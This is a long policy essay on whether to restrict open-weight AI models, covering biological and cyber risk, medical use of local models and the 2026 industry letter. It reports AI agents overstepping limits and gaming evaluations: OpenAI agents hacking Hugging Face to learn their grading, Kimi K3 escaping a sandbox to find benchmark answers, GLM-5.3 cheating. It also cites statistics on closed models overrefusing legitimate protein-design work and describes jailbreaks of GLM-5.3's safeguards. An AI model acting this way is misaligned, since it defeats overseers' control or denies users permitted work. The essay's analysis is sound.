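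Chip controls act earlier, by making it harder to train a strong model. Amodei argues that without American chips, China makes too few advanced chips to build more powerful models than the United States. But Kratsios said Moonshot had obtained advanced chips directly and also used computing clusters in Thailand. Congress is considering bills to tighten the controls. Ahmed (2026) reported in November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. In the second row of the illustrative table, lengthening the delay from three months to nine would raise the deaths averted from 12,500 to 37,500.

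Chip controls would do little to stop people from building small biological sequence models, some of which cost only tens of thousands of dollars to train. Even withholding such a model's code may not help for long. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can recreate these models from limited published information. If they can, an attacker doesn't have to wait for another developer to publish one.

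An agreement with China could buy the most time, because Chinese companies publish the strongest open models. Even if both countries want to prevent biological attacks, as Amodei argues, each government would need a way to check what the other's developers were training and publishing. Tighter chip controls might make Beijing less willing to cooperate. Beijing could also restrict exports of its own models without an agreement, as it was reportedly considering in July.

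### Uses for a few months

AISI treats open models' lag in cyber ability as time to prepare. Defenders can use the leading closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download an equally capable model. Biological defences generally take longer to prepare, and three months would not be enough to develop, manufacture and stockpile a vaccine from scratch. A short delay could still help if a stockpile was nearly complete, but only against the diseases it covered.

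Screening DNA orders is better suited to a short delay. Many of the necessary changes concern software, staff and rules, so a government with a law already prepared could plausibly make progress within months. The benefit would depend on how many manufacturers took part, since an attacker could look for one that didn't screen.

Developers can also use the time to find faults in the model. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before its release. With OpenAI's external filters turned off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request in the test. The same fix would give less protection in an open model, because users could undo it.

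For an open release, measuring how much the model helps people in a laboratory would be more useful. Hong's trial ran for eight weeks, so a three-month delay could cover the laboratory work for a similar trial, though probably not the planning and analysis as well. A developer that recruited participants in advance could have results before a rival caught up.

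## The case for restriction without biological risk

If better trials showed that AI models give attackers no useful help with biology, supporters of withholding weights would have to rely on cyberattacks, already the leading concern in the debate in 2026, and on other worries: models that act against the intentions of their users or developers, fraud and sexual abuse imagery, and use by hostile states. Any of these could justify some restriction if open weights make the problem worse than closed models do. Justifying a permanent ban would also require the harm to be very large or very hard to repair.

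### Kimi K3's hacking ability

On 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI published a joint evaluation of the model. It covered only the model's cyber abilities.

Their main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It consists of 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs websites' code in Chrome. The model receives a flaw and tries to build an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, up to running arbitrary code on the target.

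Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, compared with an average of 76.2 for the leading American models and 24.4 for GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the leading models reached it on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

Kimi K3 did better in a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. The simulation had no defenders, and the model started with access to the network. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network. The security company Irregular ran the model on its own machines and reached a compatible conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security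 Benchmarks* reports that the model was particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack by adapting published techniques.

The scores probably understate how useful Kimi K3 is to a criminal compared with its American rivals. The testers switched off the safeguards that American companies run on their services, which ordinary customers can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from developing exploits or attacking the network. A criminal must therefore choose between a stronger model that may refuse and report the request and a weaker one that will attempt the task.

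The Decoder suggests one reason why Kimi K3 was so far behind on hacking despite its general strength. If Moonshot trained it partly on Claude's answers, as the White House alleges, those answers would have included little about advanced attacks, because Anthropic's service blocks such requests. Safeguards on closed models would then also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones. This explanation is speculative, and any such effect was brief.

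### Z.AI's delay and Moonshot's data removal

On 14 August, Z.AI announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). The dangerous ability that prompted this staged release was hacking rather than biology. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary precautions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

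The two weeks did little to improve GLM-5.3's safeguards. Researchers at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past them in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) concludes that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers can do. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, and anyone with the weights could have trained the refusals away anyway. The more important finding is that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help. In April, Anthropic had limited its own Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders because it considered the same ability too dangerous for wider release.

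Irregular's results were less dramatic. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It still trailed the leading closed models, by six to seven months according to Barry's estimate.

Moonshot tried to make the model itself worse at hacking. Its engineers noticed that Kimi K3.1 Pro was getting better at hacking during training, and traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. They removed both before the open release but kept ordinary coding tasks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of the test Moonshot then ran. The model received a program, such as the Linux kernel, with its source code and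 a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had three attempts to take control of the program.

| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the data removal | 90.5% |

The figures for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points without the removal, which took away 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. Much of the skill evidently comes from learning to program well, which no developer of a coding model wants to give up. Data filtering looks less promising for hacking than for virology, where a developer can leave out the whole subject and lose little that most customers need.

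Moonshot also stated a rule that its open weights should not extend the absolute frontier of cyber ability. It says Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. As Maier points out, outsiders can't check this because the comparison uses Moonshot's own benchmark.

Moonshot's rule is looser than the one Meta used for Code World Model. Meta compared its model with ones anyone could already download, while Moonshot compares its model with closed ones, whose developers can block attackers. A model could therefore satisfy Moonshot's rule and still be the most dangerous one that a criminal can run in private. In this case, removing the data made a difference by Meta's standard, because the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's model and the released version did not. One practical merit of Moonshot's rule is that defenders will have had at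 least three months with a stronger model.

### Patching against attack

Those three months help defenders more in cybersecurity than in biology, because a company can usually fix its software much faster than anyone can develop and distribute a vaccine. Attackers and defenders can also use the same model to find flaws. Trusted defenders in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before any open model could match that model.

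In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that wide access to AI models favours defenders. Defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. Skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation without AI, so they have less to gain from it. Saxe wants American companies to publish more open models and to offer strong closed ones.

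Part of this argument supports restriction. Saxe says that attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, because dedicated teams would monitor and block them. He also says that attackers can make open models more useful by removing the safety training and further training the models for attacks. If so, open weights matter most to the people whom closed services would catch. And if experts gain little because they can already break into any system, the added danger comes from less skilled criminals.

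Open weights have helped defenders too. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* recounts how Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, decrypting files the agents had left behind and reconstructing the attack. Running such a model privately also keeps evidence of a break-in away from outside companies. Open models are also cheap. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A small hospital could afford to test its own network at that price, but a criminal could also afford to attack thousands.

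Writing a fix is only part of the work, because people also have to install it. Suppose half of the machines still exposed to a known flaw receive the fix every six weeks. After $t$ weeks, the share still exposed is

$$2^{-t/6}.$$

At that illustrative rate, 79 per cent of machines remain exposed after two weeks, 22 per cent after three months and 5 per cent after six months. A two-week delay like Z.AI's helps defenders very little, while a delay of three to six months could prevent most of the exposure to flaws they already know about. Old equipment that nobody updates would stay vulnerable however long the delay lasted.

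The autumn of 2026 tested these expectations. In October, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and after more than a month there was little public sign of harm. A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his claim but admitted he was nervous about it, and gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability.

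One of Lambert's examples is a test in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. An attacker would still have had to get people to visit the site, so finding the flaw was only one step in an attack. Lambert thinks the disruption has so far been confined to organisations running large digital products, though this could change. Lambert's best guess is that more people and resources were going into patching, so some of the disclosures may reflect defenders' work rather than new attacks.

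Cyberattacks can still do enormous damage before anyone repairs it. NotPetya, a Russian attack in 2017 that spread from computer to computer, cost more than $10 billion by a White House estimate. That is well below the hundreds of billions that Seger and colleagues gave as a guide to extreme harm. An attack on hospitals or a power grid could also kill people, and nobody can take back stolen data. But an attacker would struggle to kill millions this way, and most damaged systems can be rebuilt.

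### Models that ignore instructions

The best-known cases of AI models getting out of control in 2026 happened at companies that keep their weights private. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Some other agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, while others attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious programs. Withholding weights could not have prevented these incidents, since OpenAI was running the agents itself.

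Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames such incidents on faulty test environments, which companies could have avoided by following years-old security standards. Thallam suggests that Congress could require companies to report incidents. Even if Thallam is right about the cause, open models could still lead to such incidents, because thousands of people run them and many will set up their computers less carefully than OpenAI did.

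Open models misbehave in similar ways. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online. GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in some of Irregular's tests (see also Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Nobody can correct such a fault in every downloaded copy, and some users will deliberately train their copies to be less obedient.

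Open and closed models would differ more seriously if they could earn money, rent computers and keep themselves running. An open model could download its own weights, while a closed model would have to steal them before it could operate outside its developer's control. Greenblatt tolerates open release despite the biological danger, but names this ability as a reason to change that position.

The incidents so far have done limited damage, but a permanent loss of human control would be worse than any pandemic. Someone who thinks that outcome is likely therefore has an argument for severe restrictions that doesn't depend on biological risk. But the argument also applies to closed models, and it applies before release, from the time a company first gives a model tools and network access. It supports testing and incident reporting for all capable models, and a delay in publishing any model that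 can keep itself running without human help. A ban only on publishing weights would let the companies where the worst known incidents occurred carry on as before.

### Fraud and sexual abuse imagery

Open weights add relatively little to written fraud. A message asking someone to pay an invoice looks much the same whether or not the invoice is real, so a closed model often has no basis for refusing the fraudulent request. The provider of a closed model can detect an account that sends thousands of such messages, but a small open model on a laptop can write them just as well, and withholding the most capable models wouldn't change that. Saxe observes that AI tools for deceiving people have been widely available for a few years without transforming attackers' operations, though this is an impression rather than a measurement. Cloned voices may also prove more effective than text. The losses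 can ruin individual victims, but banks can recover or refund some of the money.

Sexual abuse imagery provides much stronger evidence that open weights add risk. Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to intimate images made without the subject's consent and found that open image models pose considerable marginal risk. A closed service can refuse to make such an image and report the user. Someone with an open image model at home can train it on photographs of a particular person without anyone else knowing. The harm is also hard to repair, because copies can circulate for years.

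The models used to produce child sexual abuse material are mostly small image generators that people have already downloaded, so withholding a new language model would not remove them. More targeted measures make more sense, such as keeping abusive images out of training data and removing models customised for abuse from hosting sites. In 2025, the UK government proposed making it a crime to possess or distribute AI tools designed to produce this material. It also proposed letting authorised testers check whether ordinary models can produce it, which the law would otherwise forbid. The first proposal would ban some models, but based on their purpose rather than their capability.

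### Use by hostile states

States can use open models for espionage, propaganda, surveillance and military planning without a company monitoring them. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence. Meta replied that the model was outdated and that China was investing heavily in its own AI. The second point was much stronger by 2026, when Chinese companies were publishing the best open models. An American ban on publishing weights would therefore deprive the Chinese government of something it couldn't get at home only if the ban stopped a company from publishing a model better than China's.

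Smaller states may gain more, because they can't train a leading model themselves. A government under sanctions could lose access to a closed American service overnight, but it can keep using downloaded weights indefinitely. It could also download them from a Chinese developer, so this argument also supports a joint restriction rather than an American one.

The harm can be lasting, especially where a government uses AI to identify and imprison its opponents. But Amodei, who considers authoritarian power a greater danger than any form of misuse, thinks open weights are irrelevant to the worst case, in which a state trains a powerful model in secret. Controls on chips and distillation address that danger more directly than restrictions on open weights would. Pre-release tests would help little, because much of what a repressive government wants AI to do, such as translate messages and sort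 through records, is ordinary office work.

### Which restrictions would survive

Without biological risk, a permanent ban on publishing capable models would lose its main support. A biological attack could kill millions, and defenders couldn't quickly repair the harm. Cyberattacks usually do more limited harm, and a ban would deprive defenders of private, inexpensive tools while attackers continued to use models already online. Loss of control of AI could be as bad as a pandemic or worse, but it would justify a ban on open models alone only if the danger came mainly from them.

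Without biological risk, there would still be a case for delaying the release of open weights, and in some ways a stronger one, because a few months is long enough to fix a lot of software. The delay would need to be longer than Z.AI's, and it should depend on the model's hacking ability, because there would be little reason to delay a model that is no better at hacking than those already available. The delay would do the most good if developers gave defenders a stronger model in the meantime, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

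Mandatory testing would need the least revision. Testers could drop the virology questions and still test whether a model can hack and whether it obeys instructions. Most failures would then justify delaying release to work further on the model, rather than withholding it permanently.

Companies could also keep withholding weights voluntarily, and their commercial reasons would be unaffected. To justify this on safety grounds without citing biology, they would have to show that the model gives attackers a substantial advantage over defenders. Almost no misuse argument would remain against biological sequence models, so developers could restore the virus data they had removed, and virologists would no longer need special access to it.

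## Medical and biological research on locally run models

Restricting open weights would hurt hospitals and biology laboratories, among others. Many of them run downloaded models on their own computers, mainly to keep patient records private. Some biologists also do so because closed models refuse many legitimate biology requests. How much these users would lose depends largely on whether they need the newest models, and most published medical work uses older ones.

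### Why hospitals run their own models

A doctor who asks a closed model about a patient usually sends part of the patient's record to another organisation's computers, and data-protection rules often restrict this. *Locally deployed large language model for real‐world lecanemab eligibility pre‐screening* (Miklitz, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason cloud models are often unsuitable for routine care. Some hospitals would hesitate to send the data even where the law allowed it. Thomas Buckley, a doctoral student at Harvard, sees "something fundamentally different about data leaving the hospital", even when a trusted company receives it (quoted in Gaige, *Open-Source AI Matches Top Proprietary LLM in Solving Tough Medical Cases*).

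A downloaded model also stays the same until its user changes it. Scientists need a fixed version to repeat an experiment, and a hospital needs one to be sure its doctors are using the model it tested. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* advises hospitals to consider freezing the version and testing again before any upgrade. The developer of a closed model can retire it, and then nobody can repeat the experiments that used it.

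Local fine-tuning can make a small model good at a narrow task. *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models* describes a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on labelled reports about prostate scans and tissue samples. The model extracted every required item correctly from 90 per cent of reports, about as well as a second human annotator, and needed only desktop-grade hardware. A similar-sized model that other developers had specialised for medicine in general did so for 39 per cent.

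Local models have no per-request fee and work without an internet connection, which matters to a rural clinic. In *Domain-specific versus general large language models*, researchers used one laptop without a separate graphics processor for their whole experiment on Portuguese clinical reports. Larger models are much more expensive to run. University Hospital Basel used a server with eight high-end NVIDIA chips. A hospital that runs its own model also has to maintain it.

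### Diagnosis and record-keeping

*Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses* (Buckley, Crowe and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 405B on 70 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two doctors scored the model's lists of possible diagnoses. Llama's list included the right answer in 70 per cent of cases and GPT-4's in 64 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Llama might have memorised some of these cases in training, so the team also tested it on 22 cases published after its training data ended. Its list included the right answer in 73 per cent of those.

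The result shows that an open model had caught up with GPT-4 as of 2023, when an earlier study collected its answers, but not that Llama matched the best closed model of August 2024. The cases were also tidy summaries, whereas a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order.

Open models can still be far behind closed ones on tasks that require several correct decisions at once. *Influence of structured output constraints on GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro* compared models on choosing how to carry out a radiology scan. Open models nearly matched closed ones on the type of scan and the part of the body, but GPT-5-Thinking got every element right in 76 per cent of cases, while the best open models did so in 41 per cent.

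Much everyday use is the less demanding work of turning written reports into structured data. Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues (2026), in *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models*, ran five open models on 300 German radiology reports at the Basel hospital. The best, gpt-oss-120b, recorded where cancer had spread with 97.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 98.4 per cent for human coders. Most sites had no cancer, so a program that always answered "absent" would have scored about 93 per cent. On the harder question of whether treatment was working, the model scored 78.3 per cent and the humans 86.0 per cent.

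In Bonn, Miklitz and colleagues used the same model to help find patients who might be eligible for lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug. The model extracted facts from memory-clinic reports, and fixed rules then sorted the patients. On 99 reports set aside for testing, the system's results matched the doctors' joint verdict 94 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a system that extracted the facts with hand-written rules. The team proposes the system as a screening aid supervised by a clinician.

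A model built for medicine can be much smaller still. MedGemma 1.5, an open model from Google, has 4 billion parameters. The table compares its accuracy with that of Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, using percentages from the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026).

| Task | MedGemma 1.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 69.1 | 95.1 |
| Expert-level questions, text only | 16.4 | 78.2 |
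| Skin conditions | 73.5 | 84.0 |
| Retinal photographs | 76.8 | 63.4 |
| Pathology images | 70.0 | 59.1 |
| MRI scans | 64.7 | 55.5 |
| CT scans | 61.1 | 61.0 |

MedGemma does very poorly at expert reasoning but matches or beats the models it was compared with on several kinds of image. Google had trained it on other scans from the collections used in the MRI and CT tests, so it might do worse at an unfamiliar hospital. Google says it needs further fine-tuning before clinical use. Google trained it partly by distillation from larger models, so a developer can keep a powerful model private and still publish a small medical one derived from it.

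### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

Chinese hospitals adopted open models fastest. In *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched the public announcements of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals. The first hospital announced its use of DeepSeek on 10 February 2025, within weeks of the model's release. By late June, 48 of the hospitals had announced 58 deployments, at least 37 of them on private systems. Hospitals most often wanted help with diagnosis.

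Testing did not keep up with adoption. Only 21 of the 58 announcements mentioned an assessment before use, 13 gave results, and none explained how the hospital had obtained them. Hospitals may have done tests they didn't announce, but outside evidence was also scarce, with only two evaluations published before April.

*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of seven models on real records from ten Chinese hospitals. The tests were run in February and March 2025 but not published until November 2026. DeepSeek R1 and a reasoning version of GPT-4o tied for first place, each diagnosing 30 of 47 patients correctly. The researchers also pressed the models to write false medical claims with supporting references. R1 eventually did so in 49 of 50 attempts and the GPT model in 35.

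A model's willingness to write propaganda matters less in a tool for hospital staff than in a public chatbot. Invented evidence is a more serious problem for doctors, and between 39 and 73 per cent of the references that models gave with the false claims were hallucinated, depending on the model. Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek's online service and translated the records into English, so a hospital's own copy might behave differently.

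Running the model locally also makes each hospital responsible for security, as *Application and challenges of DeepSeek in primary care in China* points out. A small clinic may protect its computers less well than a large cloud company would.

### Legitimate questions that closed models refuse

Developers of closed models block some biology requests to prevent misuse, and their filters also catch ordinary research. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, May 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design requests. These covered 47 tasks, each in three versions that differed only in the protein: a harmless human one, one from a serious pathogen, and a "dual-use" one, such as a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled pathogen. Another 15 requests were plainly harmful. The table gives the percentage of requests each model refused.

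| Model | Weights | Harmless protein | Dual-use protein | Plainly harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 76.6 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 57.9 | 87.7 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 3.8 | 17.0 | 96.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 3.0 | 81.7 | 100 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 91.5 | 95.3 | 100 |
| GLM-5 | Open | 0.4 | 8.9 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

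Many of these refusals are avoidable. Grok refused every plainly harmful request but only 3 per cent of the harmless ones. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 refused a third of the harmless requests, and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused over three-quarters. Both versions refused every dual-use request, so Opus 4.7 showed no gain there.

Open models also refuse some harmless requests. Kimi K2.6 refused more of them than any other model, which is odd because Kimi K2.5 had refused only about a fifth of hazardous requests in Meta's tests. The team used Kimi through an online service, which may have affected the result. DeepSeek V3.2 is more typical of the open models in the test. It shows the difficulty for policy because it refused none of the scientists' harmless requests but also helped with nearly every plainly harmful one.

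In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave closed models longer jobs that involved data files. They took 61 routine tasks from published research, such as designing small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent, depending on the model and the software running it. Most refusals came from the company's filter before the model had started work. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks, and the model declined another 4 per cent.

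The filters seemed to react to alarming words more than to danger. Wintermute and colleagues also wrote 46 tasks with a hazard hidden in the data, and nearly every system refused these less often than the routine ones. The researchers don't count every refusal of a routine task as a mistake, since some of that research could also be misused, so their figures for routine tasks are an upper limit on wrongful refusals.

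Models refuse less often when the biology is simpler. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that most of the 52 models it covers answered the large majority of harmless questions. Refusals mainly affect people who design proteins or study pathogens and toxins, and they are more disruptive when a model works through many steps, because one refusal can stop the whole job. It is unclear how many of these scientists switch to open models as a result.

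### Vetted access for biologists

OpenAI acknowledges on its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* page that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers", and it offers selected institutions a less restricted service. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to explain who they are and what they plan to do. In April 2026, OpenAI also introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model built specifically for life scientists.

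These schemes could give a blocked biologist much of what they want from an open model while letting the developer monitor use. They suit established institutions best. Applicants for GPT-Rosalind needed strong security and governance controls (Axios, *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, 2026), which a small laboratory may lack. OpenAI at first accepted only customers in the United States (Tarre, *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026) and opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide five months later (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). Under a separate programme, OpenAI pays the access costs of selected developers working on disease surveillance, diagnostics and vaccines (The Decoder, *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*).

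A virologist whose application for access to a closed model is rejected has few alternatives if governments also restrict open weights. A government that delayed open releases could reduce this harm by requiring developers to offer vetted access, with deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal.

### What a delay would cost

Medical studies of language models usually appear long after the models they test. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 papers and found that the average age of the newest model in a study rose from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen in mid-2026. For randomised trials, the median was 21 months. Slow journals explain only part of this delay. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) looked at journal articles published after a newer model had replaced the one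 they tested, and found that about four-fifths were submitted after the replacement was already out.

These figures cover closed models as well as open ones, and they describe publications rather than what hospitals use. They suggest many medical researchers could tolerate a six-month delay, because they already choose older models. But a team that always used the newest open model would have to wait the full six or twelve months.

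The Basel study allows a rough estimate of the effect of such delays, because its five models came out between December 2024 and August 2025. If developers had released each model six months late, and the hospital had chosen one soon after gpt-oss-120b's actual release, it would have had to use Llama 3.3, losing 9 percentage points on treatment response and about 2 on the spread of cancer. A month later it could have used QwQ, a better model, which would have reduced the losses to 4.6 and 0.2 points. With a twelve-month delay, the first of the five, Llama 3.3, would not have been available until December 2025.

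Other studies also find that the accuracy lost by using an older or smaller model depends on the task. *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models* found that Llama 3.3 scored 0.73 out of 1 for finding symptoms, while gpt-oss-120b, released eight months later, scored 0.88. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, which concerned lung disease, found that the larger version of gpt-oss was hardly more accurate than the smaller one.

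A delay that covered only the most capable models would not have affected most of this work. It would probably have applied to Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, which were among the strongest open models at release, but not to MedGemma or the models used at the Basel hospital, which couldn't have run much larger ones anyway. But small models keep improving, so a rule based on a fixed level of biological ability could eventually cover the ones hospitals use.

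Nobody can yet calculate how many lives these differences in accuracy would save. Gaige cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 795,000 Americans a year. If newer local models could prevent one in a thousand of those cases, a purely illustrative figure, a six-month delay would leave about 400 more people dead or permanently disabled, and a twelve-month delay about 800. Under Greenblatt's guess about biological attacks, a six-month delay averts 25,000 deaths if half of attackers depend on the withheld model, or 250 if the guess is a hundred times too high. The medical estimate needs better evidence, since only 2.5 per cent of the papers Bin Tareaf and colleagues counted used a randomised, controlled or prospective design.

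### Hosting closed models privately

A hospital can sometimes use a closed model without exposing its records. The University of California, San Francisco runs Versa, a secure internal service built on OpenAI's models that complies with American health-privacy law. *Development and Validation of a Generative Artificial Intelligence-Based Pipeline* reports that a system based on Versa extracted data from 424 prostate-scan reports with a median accuracy of 98.1 per cent. For a large American hospital, this kind of arrangement is a good substitute for open weights where privacy is the main concern.

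It substitutes less well for the other benefits. The hospital can keep a fixed version only if the developer agrees to keep running it, and can fine-tune the model only in ways the developer permits. Access can also end suddenly, as it did when Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers in June. *Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs* names continuity of access, rather than privacy, as an advantage of open models.

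A developer could go further and install a locked copy of its model on a server inside the hospital. The hospital could then keep its data private, stay on one version and work without an internet connection, and the developer might also allow local fine-tuning. But every installed copy would give thieves another chance to steal the weights, so developers would probably offer this only to large, well-protected hospitals. A small clinic with a poor connection would have to rely on open models that are already public, which it could keep using if restrictions applied only to new releases.

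## Competition and national independence

Hospitals and laboratories account for only part of the demand for open models. Businesses also use them to save money or to build their own products, and governments value them because a foreign supplier could cut off access to other models. These interests shaped the dispute of July 2026 far more than biology did.

### The July letter

On 20 July, four days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Axios reported that some US officials were trying again to limit American use of Chinese open models, after colleagues had blocked several earlier plans. One plan would have put Chinese AI laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so that American companies needed a licence to deal with them. Another would have let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.

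The industry's open letter appeared on 24 July. The copy NVIDIA first posted has 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. PPC Land's count of 77 includes both, so it probably dates from after the letter's first day. By 3 August more than 270 had signed, including NVIDIA, but Anthropic never did.

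The signatories argue that startups, universities and public bodies can build on a strong open model without training their own or paying top prices for every task. Many companies can host the same weights, which adds competition in models, cloud services and chips. Customers can keep their own data and avoid dependence on one supplier. The signatories want the government to expand access to computing power and avoid "premature restrictions" that would drive innovation overseas.

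They acknowledge that a developer loses control of weights after release. But they discuss attack and defence only in cybersecurity and never mention biological weapons, so someone worried about biological misuse could accept all their economic claims and still want restrictions. Amodei came close to this position in his reply for Anthropic. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control.

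The administration backed away from sanctions and trade bans for the time being after the industry objected, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) noted that, as of mid-October, the administration had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. Attention then moved to government purchasing, and in November two House committees recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk parts of critical infrastructure while building an American alternative.

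### Self-interest on both sides

David Sacks, the White House adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. An unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months those laboratories or their allies brought the administration a proposal to ban open models. Amodei denied that this was Anthropic's aim.

OpenAI signed the letter, but this revealed little about which rules it would accept, since a company can consistently oppose a ban and support rules that would burden its rivals. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies as warning policymakers about powerful open models. OpenAI's spokesperson also said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and called for national rules.

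The signatories have interests too. The table's last column is a judgement based on how each group makes money.

| Signatories | Examples | Likely effect of open weights on their business |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | NVIDIA, AMD, Intel | More organisations run models, so they sell more chips |
| Hosting companies | Together AI, Groq | They can sell access to models they didn't pay to develop |
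| Computer makers | Dell, Lenovo | Customers need machines to run models themselves |
| Open-model developers | Meta, Mistral, Reflection | A restriction could stop them publishing their own models |
| Corporate users | DoorDash | Lower costs and a wider choice of supplier |
| Mainly closed developers | OpenAI, Google | Cheaper rivals, though both also publish some open models |

Even the alternatives to a ban that each side suggests tend to benefit that side. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would hold back Anthropic's cheapest rivals, and a large company can afford mandatory testing more easily than a small one. If the government pays for more computing power, as the signatories ask, NVIDIA will probably sell many of the chips.

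Nearly everyone's position matches their interests, so those interests can't show who is right. They are more useful as a reason to prefer evidence that outsiders can check. Anyone can repeat a benchmark on downloaded weights, but only Anthropic can see the customer records behind its reports of misuse. Amodei's support for exempting less capable models from startups and universities weakens the charge that he is acting out of self-interest, since the exemptions would protect many of the small competitors that a rule designed to benefit Anthropic would target.

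### Estimates of the savings

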